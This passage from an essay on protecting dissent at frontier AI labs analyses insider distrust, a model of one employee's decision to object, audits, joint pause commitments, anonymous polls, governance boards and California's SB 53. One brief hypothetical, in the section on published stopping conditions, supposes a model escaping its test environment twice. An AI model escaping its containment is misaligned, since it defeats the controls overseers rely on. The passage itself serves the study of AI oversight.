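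A written policy is of little use to staff who do not know about it or expect it to fail. In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was "not well-informed" about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

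People campaigning for better protection conducted these interviews, and distrustful employees may have been more willing to talk to them. AIWI has since invited staff at six labs to take an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, about their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. The survey should give a better idea of how common distrust is, although distrustful employees may again be more likely to answer. SB 53 may also have made staff better informed, because it requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights.

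### Why legal protection does little for Helen

Helen, from the earlier example, thinks a release is unsafe but keeps quiet because she trusts only her own company to lead. She objects only if *m*(*p*Δ − *qL*) is greater than *K*, and with her numbers that expression is −2.

| What changes | Left side | Personal loss (*K*) | Does Helen object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 2 | No |
| A law removes her entire personal loss | −2 | 0 | No |
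| Outside reviewers raise her chance of success (*p*) from 5 to 10 percent | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| A protected role cuts her chance of being sidelined (*q*) from 30 to 10 percent | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| A credible rival or regulator halves the influence she could lose (*L*) | 4 | 2 | Yes |

A law could reduce *q* as well as *K* if Helen feared only dismissal. But her manager can keep her on full pay and stop inviting her to important meetings. She might struggle to prove in court that this was retaliation, and a settlement would not restore her influence.

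She may also be right that a delay would help a more dangerous rival. If so, a measure that only pushed her to object could make the outcome worse. A better measure would let her raise the concern with someone who can check whether the release is dangerous and whether the rival would benefit from a delay.

### Measures that change the calculation

**Outside reviewers** can confirm a warning, so that it doesn't depend on the standing of the person who gave it. They can also find the problem themselves, in which case Helen doesn't need to object. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's scheme is still voluntary. In September 2026 its governor asked for recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors embedded in the companies, according to Moses's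 *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

Reviewers need to be independent, but few people are qualified, and some of them move between outside research, AI labs and government. According to the contributors' notes in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check AI companies' claims, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. An auditor who hopes to work at a lab may be reluctant to embarrass it.

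**Joint commitments** reduce the fear of helping a rival. In the earlier example, this fear lowered the value of a delay from 100 to 70. If every leading company had to stop for the same danger, the value would return to 100. "Pacing the Frontier" showed that staff at different labs would jointly ask for such an arrangement, but it did not bind any of their employers.

**Published conditions for stopping** could let employees argue about facts instead of strategy. If a company has promised to pause after a model escapes its test environment twice, an employee who reports the second escape is asking the company to keep its promise. She does not have to dispute whether it should lead in AI. SB 53 makes such promises more useful because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and lets any employee report a breach to the authorities without showing that anyone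 was likely to die.

The same rule gives companies a reason to write vague conditions. They can also change their frameworks, but must publish a justification for any material change. A condition therefore protects dissent best if someone outside management has to agree before the company weakens it.

**Anonymous internal polls** protect people who would never object alone. A poll could ask staff whether they doubt that a model is ready for release and what share of their colleagues they think have doubts. If 40 percent had doubts but everyone guessed that only 10 percent did, publishing the results inside the company would weaken the kind of norm Li and Van den Steen describe. One answer has little influence, and anonymity is hard to guarantee in a team of six, but Helen could answer honestly without publicly opposing her company.

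**Hiring people who do not share the company's view of the race** would bring in staff who think they could do as much good elsewhere. Their *L* is lower, so they have less to lose by objecting. A lab could still screen for its mission by asking whether candidates care how AI turns out, without requiring them to believe that the company must win. The new recruits would need some say over decisions, because if they all worked in a department that leaders could ignore, their objections would not make leaders any more careful.

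### Why a group should bind itself in advance

Companies are least likely to welcome these measures when they need them. For this reason, Bénabou argues, groups gain by protecting dissenters in advance.

Suppose people in the earlier example of his model of collective denial care much more about hope, so that *s* is 2 instead of 0.25.

| News about the project | Payoff if everyone faces bad news | Payoff if everyone denies bad news |
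|---|---|---|
| Good (nine times in ten) | 29 | 25 |
| Bad (one time in ten) | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 26.1 | 23 |

When the news is bad, denial makes everyone better off by 5, because the hope they enjoy outweighs the harm that follows. They would all vote to silence a colleague who brought the news up again. But people who know that their group ignores bad news cannot fully trust good news, so each of them loses 4 whenever the project really is good. Before knowing whether the news will be good or bad, they would all choose to protect the person who brings bad news.

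This works in a lab only if leaders cannot remove the protection as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A company could sign a contract with outside auditors that managers cannot cancel before a release, or give safety staff the right to address the board and let only the board withdraw that right. It should make these commitments before anyone knows which model will cause the argument. Bénabou also mentions appointing devil's advocates. Colleagues may be less likely to see an objection as disloyal when raising it is someone's job, but they may also find it easier to ignore.

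### Boards that guard the mission

Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can stop leaders from abandoning a mission after recruiting people to serve it. They also warn that outside funders may demand a different mission in return for money, and they expect organisations with their own endowments to be more productive. An endowment is unlikely to cover the cost of training frontier models, so labs depend on investors and need some other safeguard.

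At OpenAI, that safeguard is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. But the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the arrangement began. The foundation also held about 26 percent of the company, so its ability to fund good causes depends heavily on OpenAI's value, which a delay to protect the mission could reduce.

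Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the share price because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the board, but under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

Both bodies give the mission legal weight, but neither takes part in everyday decisions, so they depend on managers and staff to tell them about dangers. California's quarterly reports to directors could help if staff trust the channel enough to use it. The trustees also have to decide what the mission requires. If they share the belief that their company must lead, they may approve the shortcuts that worry an objector.

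Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a board that guards the mission can also lose to employees who understand the mission differently. Seven months later, the signatories of "A Right to Warn" wrote that they did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted that passage.

### What protecting dissent could cost

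Wider protection could lead to leaks of dangerous information. An employee who explains why a model is unsafe may have to describe how it helps with a weapon or which security flaw it exploited. This risk is a good reason for SB 53 to protect reports to officials rather than to everyone, but a weaker reason to exclude outside experts the company has hired. A company could agree in advance which reviewers staff may contact and what they may share, which might have prevented the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR.

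Reviews also take time. With Helen's numbers, an objection has an expected benefit of 5, so pausing a release to hear it makes sense only if the loss from the delay is less than 5. A short review with a fixed deadline will often meet this test, but an open-ended one may not. The loss is greatest when rivals keep going, so slow procedures are easier to defend if every company has them.

Some complaints will be insincere. An employee who expects to be fired might report a danger to gain protection, and large rewards would make insincere reports more tempting. Bénabou notes that listeners may suspect a dissenter whose interests differ from theirs. Evidence that others can check is a better safeguard than guesses about motives. SB 53 protects only people with reasonable cause for their belief, and it lets companies punish unrelated misconduct. But strict standards also discourage honest people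 who are unsure. LawAI found that an employee who uses the anonymous channel in good faith may still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her, because the law requires more evidence for protection than for using the channel.

Finally, constant argument could damage the cohesion that makes committed teams productive. Bénabou's model suggests when that cohesion is worth protecting. Suppose a struggling project would still give each person a benefit worth twice her effort if everyone worked on it. Because her own effort brings her only a fifth of that benefit, staff who faced the bad news would stop working and all lose out, whereas shared optimism would keep them going. A difficult safety research project may be like this, since it can be useful even if it probably falls short of its goal. A dangerous release is different, because harder work on it does more harm.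 A lab could therefore leave its research teams to their optimism and concentrate its protection of dissent on decisions to train or release a model.
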